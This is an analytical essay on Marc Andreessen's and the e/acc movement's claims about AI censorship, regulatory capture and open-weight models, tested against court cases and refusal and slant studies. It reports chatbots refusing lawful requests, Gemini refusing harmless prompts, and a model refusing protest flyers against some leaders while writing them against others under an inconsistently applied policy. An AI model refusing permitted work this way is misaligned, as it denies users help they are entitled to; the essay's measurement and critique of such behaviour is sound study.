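# Marc Andreessen and the accelerationists on AI censorship and open models

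## What does Marc Andreessen mean by AI censorship, and does his argument hold?

Marc Andreessen is an American software developer and investor. He co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded the browser company Netscape, and in 2009 started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, with Ben Horowitz. The firm invests in young technology companies, including AI companies, and argues for their interests in Washington. Andreessen was also an early investor in Facebook and sat on its board. According to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he supported Democrats such as Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, then endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and gave at least $4.5 million to political committees backing him.

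Since June 2023, Andreessen has argued that the people and pressures behind social media moderation are gaining control over what AI is allowed to output. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. They share his hostility to central control of AI, and like him they see freely available models and open competition as protection against it.

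Trust and safety is the industry's name for the teams and rules an online service uses to decide what content to forbid. On a social network, for example, the team writes a rule against threats, then staff and software look for posts that break it and remove them or show them to fewer people. A chatbot's developer mostly shapes the answers in advance. The general term for that work is alignment, which means making an AI system act as intended.

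The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from an enormous body of writing, then trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of good and bad ones. This training teaches the model to follow instructions, keep a civil tone and refuse some requests. The developer can also add standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and filters that check the question or the answer. AI censorship is the refusal, softening or slanting of lawful speech by an AI system. The restriction can come from the company that makes the model, or from a government that orders or presses the company to impose it. This difference matters under American law because the First Amendment binds governments but generally leaves private companies free to set the rules of their own services.

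Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, and the owner can change the rules at any time. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A downloaded copy keeps any refusals the maker trained into it, but the person who runs the copy can retrain it, and the maker cannot alter it later. Andreessen and his firm often call such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires releasing the code and information about the training.

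### The argument of June 2023

Andreessen (2023) set out his warning in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. The essay addresses five feared harms in turn, and the second, "AI Risk #2", is that AI will ruin society through the hateful or false things it writes.

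Andreessen writes that the term changed from "AI safety", used by people who feared that AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", used by people worried about social harms. The usual answer to what AI should be aligned with is human values, and he asks whose. People disagree about values, so whoever aligns a system will in practice impose some people's values on everyone who uses it.

To say who that will be, he turns to social media, where he claims "a front row seat". He says governments and activists put the platforms under massive pressure to suppress a wide range of content in the name of fighting hate speech and misinformation, and that the same two concerns now extend to AI. Here the essay links to an article on the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk released through a group of journalists after buying Twitter, and to a post by Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of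 Missouri.

Andreessen accepts that AI will have some limits. He grants that "there is no absolutist free speech position" because every country makes some content illegal, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence whether or not a law forbids them. Any platform that carries or generates speech will therefore have some restrictions. Given this concession, he can't cite the mere existence of rules in a chatbot as evidence of censorship. His complaint has to be about how far the rules go and who sets them.

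Andreessen writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He argues that once a company has a framework for restricting even the worst material, such as one specific slur or the false report that the Pope is dead, others will demand that it restrict more. These demands will come from government agencies, pressure groups and other organisations, and the cycle "can run apparently forever". He says the people who want this belong to a narrow American coastal elite, and he calls them "thought police".

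Andreessen thinks the stakes are higher than with social media because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". Rules about what AI may say would then affect whatever people do through it. This forecast bears on how bad AI censorship would be, but doesn't make it more likely. His case that it will happen depends on his slippery-slope argument.

### From "thought police" to "censorship machine"

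The concession is missing from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months later on October 16. The manifesto lists "trust and safety", along with "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. Andreessen also writes, "Our enemy is speech control and thought control", and accuses its practitioners of using Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual. He praises AI at length as a way to save lives and solve problems, but does not apply the point about speech to AI in particular. He also says that the enemies he means are bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) nonetheless called the passage "a literal enemies list" and cited the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was then on trial, as an example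 of growth without risk management or ethics. That objection fits the manifesto better than the June essay, which at least specified the restrictions he accepts.

In "AI Risk #2", the word "censorship" refers to social media. Andreessen's blunter phrases come from a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, a news and opinion outlet. He said AI had been a "censorship machine" from the start and that "it's 100% intentional", as UnHerd (2024) reported that week. His best-known line is from the same interview, which The Free Press advertised with the claim that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. In UnHerd's longer quotation, he said "a thousand times more dangerous" and then "maybe a million times", though neither figure is a measurement. The Free Press also disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in it.

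In 2023 Andreessen argued that outside pressure was deforming the platforms and had begun to reach AI. By late 2024 he was blaming the AI companies themselves. He called them "born woke" and said they had watched social media build its censorship over a decade and decided to do it up front. He said large groups of people inside the companies write the policies down and encode them into the systems. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group that publicised the interview, adds that he described social media moderators moving to AI work and "trust and safety" as a disguise for what they do. The group doesn't say how many moderators have moved.

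Andreessen's example was Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially anachronistic pictures of historical figures, including a black George Washington. Telling a model to vary the people in its pictures is a choice, and Andreessen is right that somebody wrote the policy. But a deliberate policy can have unintended results, a distinction he misses when he says "100% intentional". The policy doesn't show that anyone at Google wanted a black Washington.

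He also qualified his claim more than the headlines suggest. He described a nightmare in which one biased AI runs health care, schools and government, but said it "hasn't rolled all the way out yet" and will come "by default unless people fight it". That means people could still prevent it, so on this point the later, louder version of his argument makes a weaker claim than the earlier one and is easier to defend.

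### Two fears under one word

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs posted a copy of Andreessen's essay with objections in the margin, three of them to "AI Risk #2". He first objects that Andreessen treats people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who want speech codes on social media as one group, when they are not evidently the same people. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of human extinction, who he says "ain't exactly woke".

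This is partly unfair, because Andreessen does separate the two camps. He notes that the older one resents the takeover of its vocabulary and has proposed to call its subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". But he is wrong to assign the word "alignment" to the newer camp. One of the essay's links in that passage leads to a page about aligning AI with human values from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation best known for its fear of catastrophe. So when he writes that the proponents of "AI alignment" want to ban bad speech, he includes researchers who worry about whether a powerful system will obey its operators at all. By November 2024 he seems to have seen the two camps as actively divided, since the summary of a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, mentions growing conflicts inside the AI safety community over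 censorship.

Part of Andreessen's argument still holds after this correction, because the two groups use the same tools even where they have no politics in common. A developer that can train a model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent can use the same procedure to make it withhold a joke about a politician. Andreessen could drop his claim about a single coterie and still worry about how later managers or governments will use that procedure.

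Jacobs's second objection is harder to answer. Andreessen never addresses the question that opens the passage, whether AI will ruin society. He tells readers who favour strict limits that he "will not attempt to talk you out of this now". Yet when he reaches the fifth risk, he writes that he has explained why the first four, including social ruin, are not real. He has argued about who should judge harmful speech, but not about how much harm it does. He offers no reply to a reader who thinks false medical advice from a chatbot could kill people.

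Andreessen is also inconsistent about values. Early in the essay he promises every child a tutor that is infinitely patient, compassionate and helpful. Jacobs remarks that these are human values too, and that Andreessen finds "help" perfectly clear but "harm" hopelessly obscure. A developer that wants a compassionate tutor must decide what compassion requires when a pupil asks about suicide or religion. Any configuration of the model involves such decisions, so the question "whose values?" applies to Andreessen's preferred AI as much as to anyone else's.

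The third objection is that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use (*abusus non tollit usum*). If it were, Jacobs adds, there could be no laws at all. In response, Andreessen would have to argue that speech rules always lead to abuse. That is a historical claim, and he offers the history of social media as evidence.

### Does the slope only run one way?

He gave his fullest account of it in early 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*. He repeated that no internet service can have zero censorship. But once a company has built a system for removing terrorist recruitment and child abuse, he said, it becomes a "ring of power", like the corrupting ring in Tolkien, and everyone near the company wants to use it against something else. He dates this change to 2012 or 2013. He said rules against hate speech began with one racial slur and grew to cover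 whatever made people uncomfortable. Rules against misinformation followed, and eventually led companies to suppress the theory that the COVID virus came from a laboratory. He said that was when people inside the companies first saw that things had "spun completely out of control".

Andreessen was on Facebook's board and had money in Twitter. That inside knowledge makes his account valuable, but he also has a stake in the subject. He says the Twitter Files are "a hundred percent representative" of what he saw at other companies, and he calls the government's part in it "felonies".

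The courts have examined some of the same events. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing the platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government, and an appeals court largely upheld it in 2023, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri*. On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that would let a court hear their request, as SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* records. Because they wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show that the injury was likely to happen again, according to Reason (2024), which draws on the law professor Jonathan Adler.

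The majority therefore never decided whether officials had broken the law, so neither Andreessen nor the officials can claim the ruling as a vindication. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, calls this a missed opportunity. According to the official summary in the US Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri Revisions* (2024), the majority accepted that the government "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". But it also found that the platforms "had independent incentives to moderate content" and often used their own judgment, and it faulted the appeals court for tracing every decision back to the officials. Andreessen is right, then, that official pressure reached the platforms and sometimes affected their decisions. But his account of outsiders pushing companies down a slope leaves out the companies' own reasons to moderate.

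Meta's later retreat from fact-checking is the larger difficulty for the word "inevitability". On January 7, 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that it would end its independent fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and rely on notes written by users, as the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the old approach had "gone too far". *Facebook, Instagram to ditch fact-checking for community notes* reported that the company also said it had built its complicated moderation systems in response to societal and political pressure. Meta thereby conceded that the mechanism Andreessen describes had operated at the company, though the concession was politically convenient at the time.

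Andreessen himself says that the slide ended. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says it lasted from about 2013 to 2023, and he credits Substack, a newsletter service that promised free speech from its first day, and then Musk's takeover of Twitter, now X, with ending it. He invested in both companies. Meta's change came third. His essay declaring that the cycle could run forever appeared in 2023, the year he later gave as its end. In the essay, he acknowledged that the trend holds "with only certain exceptions", and the links beside that passage go to Twitter and Substack.

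Meta's reasons for reducing moderation are disputed. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the change to fear of retribution from Trump and to frustration with systems that made too many errors. Andreessen rejects the cynical reading and says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been working toward these views for years. Both could be partly true. But if Platformer is even half right, political power changed the rules a second time, toward less moderation, and the rules seem to follow whoever holds power. That is a good reason to fear state influence over AI, from either party, but it doesn't support the idea that restrictions can only grow, or that only one political camp will want them.

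The comparison with social media is also imperfect. When a platform deletes a post, the author usually finds out and can complain. A chatbot's refusal is visible too, and the user can try another service. A slanted answer is harder to notice, because the user never sees the answer the model would otherwise have given. In this respect AI is more worrying than social media, as Andreessen says. But he offers only anecdotes, and it would take measurement to establish whether chatbots actually slant or withhold lawful speech.

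Chatbots for children test whether Andreessen's concession that every platform will have some restrictions fits with his slippery-slope argument. He expects his own son to grow up with AI. Fortune (2023) reported his prediction that the boy, then eight, would by the age of 20 have an AI with "12 years of experience with him". A children's chatbot that declines to write sexual or very violent material withholds speech that is lawful for adults. Such material falls outside the two kinds of content that he named in 2023, the illegal and the almost universally condemned, but his broader concession allows for restricting it. The restriction is harder to reconcile with his slippery-slope argument, because a filter for children is the sort of framework that pressure groups could try to extend to everyone. By his own account, the first censorship he heard proposed for the web, in 1992, was a nudity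 filter for the Mosaic browser, which he declined to build. He could accept a filter for children without contradiction if parents choose it and adults remain free to use something else, which requires other services or models that people can run themselves.

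## Why do accelerationists expect open models and competition to prevent it?

Andreessen's remedy depends on users having alternatives. A person whose chatbot refuses a lawful question can try a competitor, or download a model and run it privately. He thinks government rules are most likely to take away those options, because large companies will shape the rules to keep competitors out. *Why AI Will Save the World* discusses this problem, known as regulatory capture, before it turns to speech.

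### Baptists, Bootleggers and a plan

Andreessen takes the terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink ruined lives, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal liquor. In the campaign for AI rules, his Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology. His Bootleggers are companies that would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He also considers anyone whose salary or grants depend on alarm about AI a probable Bootlegger. In his a16z essay, he writes that the Bootleggers win because the Baptists give them cover, even when the Baptists are right.

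Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. After the financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the reform, and they are now much larger. Their growth is weak evidence, since they might have grown without the law. Fortune (2023) also pointed out that that year's regional banking crisis exposed weaknesses outside the biggest banks.

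The mechanism is plausible even without the example. A $5 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would put a company with ten employees out of business. Andreessen told Fortune that AI is "even worse" than other industries in this respect, because the big companies are lobbying for protection from open source as well as from startups. A volunteer who publishes a modified model may have no revenue to spend on compliance. A cartel would also affect speech, because a government can pressure four companies more easily than four hundred.

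The plan at the end of the essay follows from this. Big AI companies may build as fast as they like, but they may not use "incorrect claims of AI risk" (quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*) to win government protection from competitors. Startups may build just as fast, and open source AI may spread without regulatory barriers. Andreessen defends open source here because free models put competitive pressure on companies that charge, and because anyone can learn from them. He never mentions open source in "AI Risk #2", the passage on censorship.

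In October 2023 he took the plan to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts. His written statement called claims of risk "speculative", where he had earlier called them "incorrect". The new wording is easier to defend because a risk can be unproven without being false. He also wrote that AI should not be "dictated by a few large corporations". But the plan restrains large companies only by denying them the state's protection, so it will prevent a few companies from dominating AI only if that protection is the main reason they would dominate.

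Andreessen seems to have first proposed open source as a remedy for censorship sixteen days after the essay, during a discussion of misinformation in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023). People he talked to were already discussing the idea. In an online conversation from early 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a participant named Amjad praised a leak of model weights while Andreessen and the founders of e/acc listened. Amjad wanted more such leaks and said the "overlords" who control the flow of information were harming everyone.

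In December 2023, Martin Casado told the same Senate forum on a16z's behalf that concentrated control of AI could lead to "corporate or state revisions of history" (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He proposed open source as a safeguard because many people could examine and adapt the models.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from October 2023, does not mention open source AI. Andreessen relies there on markets in general. He argues that a seller whose customers leave must improve or close, and, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He concludes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", though he later lists monopolies and cartels among the enemies of progress. The two statements are consistent if governments create the monopolies. But the cost of training AI is also a barrier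 to competition, and governments did not create it. Casado himself told the senators that academics could not afford to make large language models and would be shut out without open ones.

Andreessen's account of social media's history is another reason to doubt that markets are enough. The platforms competed for users throughout the decade he describes, yet they tightened their rules together. Competitors can adopt the same restrictions when they all face the same pressure from officials, advertisers and employees. Competition helped once someone with money wanted to run a service differently, as with Substack and Musk's Twitter. Open weights would make doing so much cheaper.

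### The e/acc case for many models

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a joke. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear an AI catastrophe. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced e/acc in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and co-founded the computing company Extropic. His main collaborator used the name bayeslord. In the conversation of early 2023, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and asked whether his wish for faster growth counted as e/acc. "Nailed it," Beff replied. That October, Andreessen put both accounts at the top of the manifesto's list of patron saints.

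The movement's founding argument starts from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) describe life and intelligence as ways for matter to capture energy and copy itself. They see companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. They want to speed this process up.

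Accelerationists also have reasons to distrust central control that don't depend on the physics. A regulator has only a simple picture of what a rule will do, and small errors grow in a chaotic system. Information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everything could act only on explanations simple enough for people to understand. If the people at the top are corrupt, everyone below suffers. The last point is the strongest for AI speech, since a single office that set the rules for every chatbot would pass its mistakes on to every user.

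Accelerationists base their case for variety on Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half of all users have a model with fitness 1 and half have one with fitness 3, and each model's number of users grows in proportion to its fitness. The average fitness starts at 2. After one round, the better model has three quarters of the users, and the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. If both models had started with fitness 2, the average would have stayed at 2. A regulator who makes all models alike would therefore stop the improvement.

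The same arithmetic shows a problem for e/acc. After four rounds the better model has about 99% of the users, so selection uses up the variety it depends on. Competition needs a steady supply of new models, and open weights can provide one because anyone can make a variant. Another problem is that "fitness" in the theorem means whatever spreads. A model might win because it is cheap, flatters people, or never embarrasses a corporate customer, and none of these makes it more likely to discuss contested subjects.

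The founding notes don't discuss open models, but in the early 2023 conversation Beff applied the argument to speech. He told developers to "stop neutering your models" and "stop censoring", and warned that whoever controls search, social media or ChatGPT controls the flow of information. As an example of useful variety, he said that during the pandemic China bet on one policy while American states tried several and learned from the results. Bayeslord feared that worry about dangerous technology would lead to worldwide surveillance.

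Verdon made access to models an explicit part of the case in December 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls the concentration of AI power in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks, especially if a mix of government and the companies that control information holds that power. He cites OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as proof that competitors keep appearing, so "You don't have to trust any one party too much". He says the world avoids a "neural tyranny" if everyone has access to the models. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) frames this as a question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms.

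Verdon concedes that the need for dense computing power and large stores of data currently favours centralisation. He expects better hardware to reverse this, and his company is trying to build it. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and free information. Applied to AI, this argument is partly circular, because people need good information to choose among models and they increasingly get their information from models.

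### Who controls the answer once the weights are public?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The question is legal to ask, its answer is disputed, and it is one of Andreessen's examples of suppressed speech. The owner of a closed model can shape the answer at five points. If the owner publishes the weights, control over a downloaded copy changes as follows.

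| Point of control | What the owner could do | What happens in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out articles that argue for a laboratory origin | The gap remains, though the user can supply documents or train the model on them |
| Later training | Reward refusals, or answers that favour one side | The habit remains, though others can retrain the model |
| Hidden instructions | Tell the model to treat the theory as misinformation | The person who runs the copy writes the instructions |
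| Output filters | Block an answer that mentions the theory | The owner's filter is gone |
| Account bans | Cut off a user who keeps asking | The user needs no account |

Publishing a model therefore ends the owner's control during the conversation, but it doesn't undo what the owner did beforehand. The two remaining problems are trained refusals and missing knowledge. Refusals are easier to fix, since someone with the skill can train them away and share the result, whereas somebody has to notice that knowledge is missing before anyone can add it.

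Most people won't run the largest models at home, because the hardware costs too much. They will use open models through hosting companies, which can add their own instructions, filters and bans. Users still benefit, because several hosts can offer the same model under different rules. But the model's original owner can decline to publish the next version. Retraining can also make a model more slanted. Dissidents can retrain the free weights, but so can a government that wants a chatbot to favour its version of history.

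Openness also gives outsiders less insight than a16z has claimed. In a paper on American leadership in open source AI, a16z defines open source software as software that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share. Casado compared open source to peer review, with thousands of people checking each line for flaws. That works for code because programmers can read it, but nobody can read a model's weights to find out why it favours one account of COVID.

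Casado answered this by repeating a claim Andreessen had made to the Senate forum in October. He wrote that recent advances "have now solved" AI's "blackbox" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its conclusions. This was wrong in 2023 and still is. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from seeking one to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic builds monitors on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

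Someone with the weights can still ask the model ten thousand questions, alter it and compare the results, all without the owner's permission. That is less transparency than Casado promised the senators, but the owner of a closed model can refuse even that.

### From the essay to a lobbying campaign

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. The firm opposed it as a burden on startups and open source. In January 2024, Andreessen discussed both the best and the worst parts of the order with the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*. But by that December, The Free Press was advertising his account of how Biden "tried to kill tech and control AI".

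He also told Cowen why open source matters for national security. His position needed some defending, because the 2023 essay calls for both free models and victory over China, and China can use free models too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from June 2023, the analyst Ben Thompson asked about this tension. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage had so thoroughly penetrated American AI companies that China probably got "nightly updates" anyway. If so, secrecy protects little. But he presented this as an assumption, and even if China does steal the models, publishing them also gives them to everyone else, including people who would misuse them.

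Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the regulatory capture argument into a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published that July. They argue that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking rules that no newcomer can satisfy, and that this has created government-enforced monopolies in one market after another. They call bad policy the greatest threat to startups, which they name "Little Tech", and promise to back politicians of either party who support them.

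The firm was then fighting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its main objection was that a developer who publishes weights cannot control what other people do with the copies. The comparison above supports this, since the owner's instructions, filters and bans don't apply to those copies. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them, so few startups would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

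Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, joined a16z in a statement that Neowin summarises as a call for rules that support open-source AI, competition and access to data. By 2025 a16z wanted Congress to replace separate state rules on AI development with a national standard, and to punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting how developers build it. In its open-source paper, a16z also asks policymakers to promote the use of open-source tools. Under the 2023 plan, governments would work with companies to manage AI's risks, but the plan's only request on open source was that there be no barriers to it.

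### Can an investor's interest be the public's?

Thompson told Andreessen in their interview that he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", or praise whatever they have invested in. Andreessen later said that a16z was "a hundred percent on the side of startups". The firm makes money when the startups it backs succeed, and a startup that builds on a free model has lower costs and doesn't have to depend on a larger rival's prices.

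Andreessen's position at Meta is more awkward, because he was a director of the company when he and Horowitz published their attack on incumbents. Meta was also the best-known American publisher of open weights, so a rule protecting open models would have helped one of the world's largest technology companies as well as startups. This blurs the line between Little Tech and Big Tech that their agenda depends on, though it doesn't make their argument false.

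Andreessen looks like a Bootlegger by the essay's own test. His stake in companies that would gain from lighter rules is grounds for suspicion if a salary from a safety organisation is. But he also says in the essay that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that their arguments should be considered on their merits, and his own arguments deserve the same treatment.

His defenders reply that private interest and public benefit can coincide, and the manifesto cites Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Cheap, modifiable models do benefit people who have no connection with a16z, such as the academics in Casado's statement. But a chatbot's user may never notice what an answer left out, which makes the answer harder to judge than a baker's bread. The interests also diverge over speech, because a startup that sells chatbots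 to banks or schools wants a cheap model and may well retrain it to avoid more subjects than the original did.

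## Do chatbots suppress lawful speech, and do open models suppress less?

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, and about three weeks later stopped it from drawing people. Users had received pictures of a female pope and a black Founding Father, Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported, and some complained that Gemini would not draw white people even when asked. But when a Washington Post reporter asked for a handsome man, an engineer and a social media influencer, Gemini drew white people.

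Reason quoted Andreessen that week as writing that the "draconian censorship and deliberate bias" in many commercial AI systems were "just the start" and would get much more intense. By December he was citing the pictures as evidence that the censorship was "100% intentional".

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. He gave two causes, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the generator to show a wide range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless prompts. The tuning was meant to counter the stereotypes that image generators reproduce from their training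 data, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, which explains that companies rewrite users' prompts to compensate. Platformer considered the refusal to draw white people a bug.

Google's account, that it intended the policy but not the pictures, is probably true. A company that wanted these pictures would have had little reason to withdraw the feature. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable", as Michigan Public (2024) reported, and promised structural changes and better checks before launch. Still, Google had an obvious motive to call the result an accident, and outsiders could not inspect the tuning.

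### Refusals since 2024

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, first measured how often chatbots refuse lawful requests in February 2024, the month of the Gemini episode. The Future of Free Speech (2025) then gave eight models the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts in August and September 2025. The prompts covered both sides of questions such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. The researchers asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

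| Model and company | Weights | Arguments answered | Posts written | All prompts | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Open | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | Closed | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Closed | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
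| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Open | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Closed | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Open | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Refusals fell from 2024 at all three companies with a figure for that year, contrary to Andreessen's prediction. The researchers had enlarged their set of prompts, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. But refusals also fell among the Facebook posts alone, where the share of prompts Anthropic's model answered rose from none to 58%. The researchers gave each model each prompt only once, and only in English.

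The six American and French models supplied arguments for every view and refused only requests to write a post promoting one. A user could learn the case for the laboratory leak from any of them, but might have to write the post without help. This restricts lawful speech, but much more narrowly than "thought police" suggests.

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests whether AI models will compose contentious speech. Its results in April 2025 showed OpenAI's models growing more reluctant on political subjects, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots*. SpeechMap later ranked OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th among 19 AI developers. Small differences in these scores mean little, because another AI model judges the answers. When SpeechMap tested replacements for its judge, most agreed with the old one on slightly less than 80% of the sample. When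 it eventually changed the judge, Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, although Anthropic's models had not changed.

Together, the two projects show that refusals have fallen at Google and Anthropic since early 2024, while OpenAI's record is mixed. The Future of Free Speech has no figures for 2023, so its comparison can't show whether refusals were rising when Andreessen wrote his essay.

### Whose critics get less help?

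*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested whether models treat some governments more gently than others. The Board's researchers put seven kinds of request to ten models and collected 13,524 responses. Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical poem criticising a leader or institution. The models refused 14% of these when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States, and 34% when it was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which all punish such criticism.

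The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump on all five attempts and refused all five requests for one against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it cited a policy against criticising "any other political leader", which it had evidently not applied to Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king.

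Andreessen's account, in which American activists and officials press for speech rules, doesn't predict this pattern, which mainly benefits foreign autocrats. The board could not establish the cause. Governments may have pressed companies, or the models may have learned the association from their training data or from training to avoid putting users at risk. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about the restrictive countries, so a single Google policy seems unlikely to explain both results.

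### Do competing chatbots lean the same way?

Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth measured slant by asking Americans to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed people the anonymised answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports the results from 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

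This is the best evidence for Andreessen's complaint about politics, because the raters didn't know which company produced each answer and Democrats saw the slant too. It doesn't show that anyone intended the slant. It also doesn't show that the answers were wrong, because readers can perceive a slant in an accurate statement.

But the result casts some doubt on his remedy. The models came from eight companies, and on 18 of the 30 questions raters saw nearly all of the answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A user who switched to a competitor's chatbot would often have found the same lean. The study measured perceived slant rather than wording, so the answers may have differed in other ways. It also found that telling a model to be neutral, which is easier than switching, significantly reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. Anyone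 can do this with a closed model.

Grok is the most direct test of whether competition brings variety. Elon Musk founded its maker, xAI, in 2023 after complaining that other companies were training their chatbots to be "woke". Grok did bring variety on refusals. Grok 4 answered all 64 of the think tank's prompts, and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems, whatever the country. Grok 4 Fast also wrote satire that depicted or endorsed violence against authorities more often than any other model, 35% of the time. Many users would want a chatbot to refuse that, even where it is legal.

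Grok's record also shows how much a model's permissiveness depends on its owner. Grok 4 Fast at first scored about 78% on SpeechMap, well below xAI's usual level. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the score rose to 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 98% without it. The reasoning version of the later Grok 4.20 scored 98.2%, but the non-reasoning version scored only 62.6%. This dropped xAI behind Mistral, a French company that had released permissive models from the start and, in SpeechMap's words, made "less noise about it".

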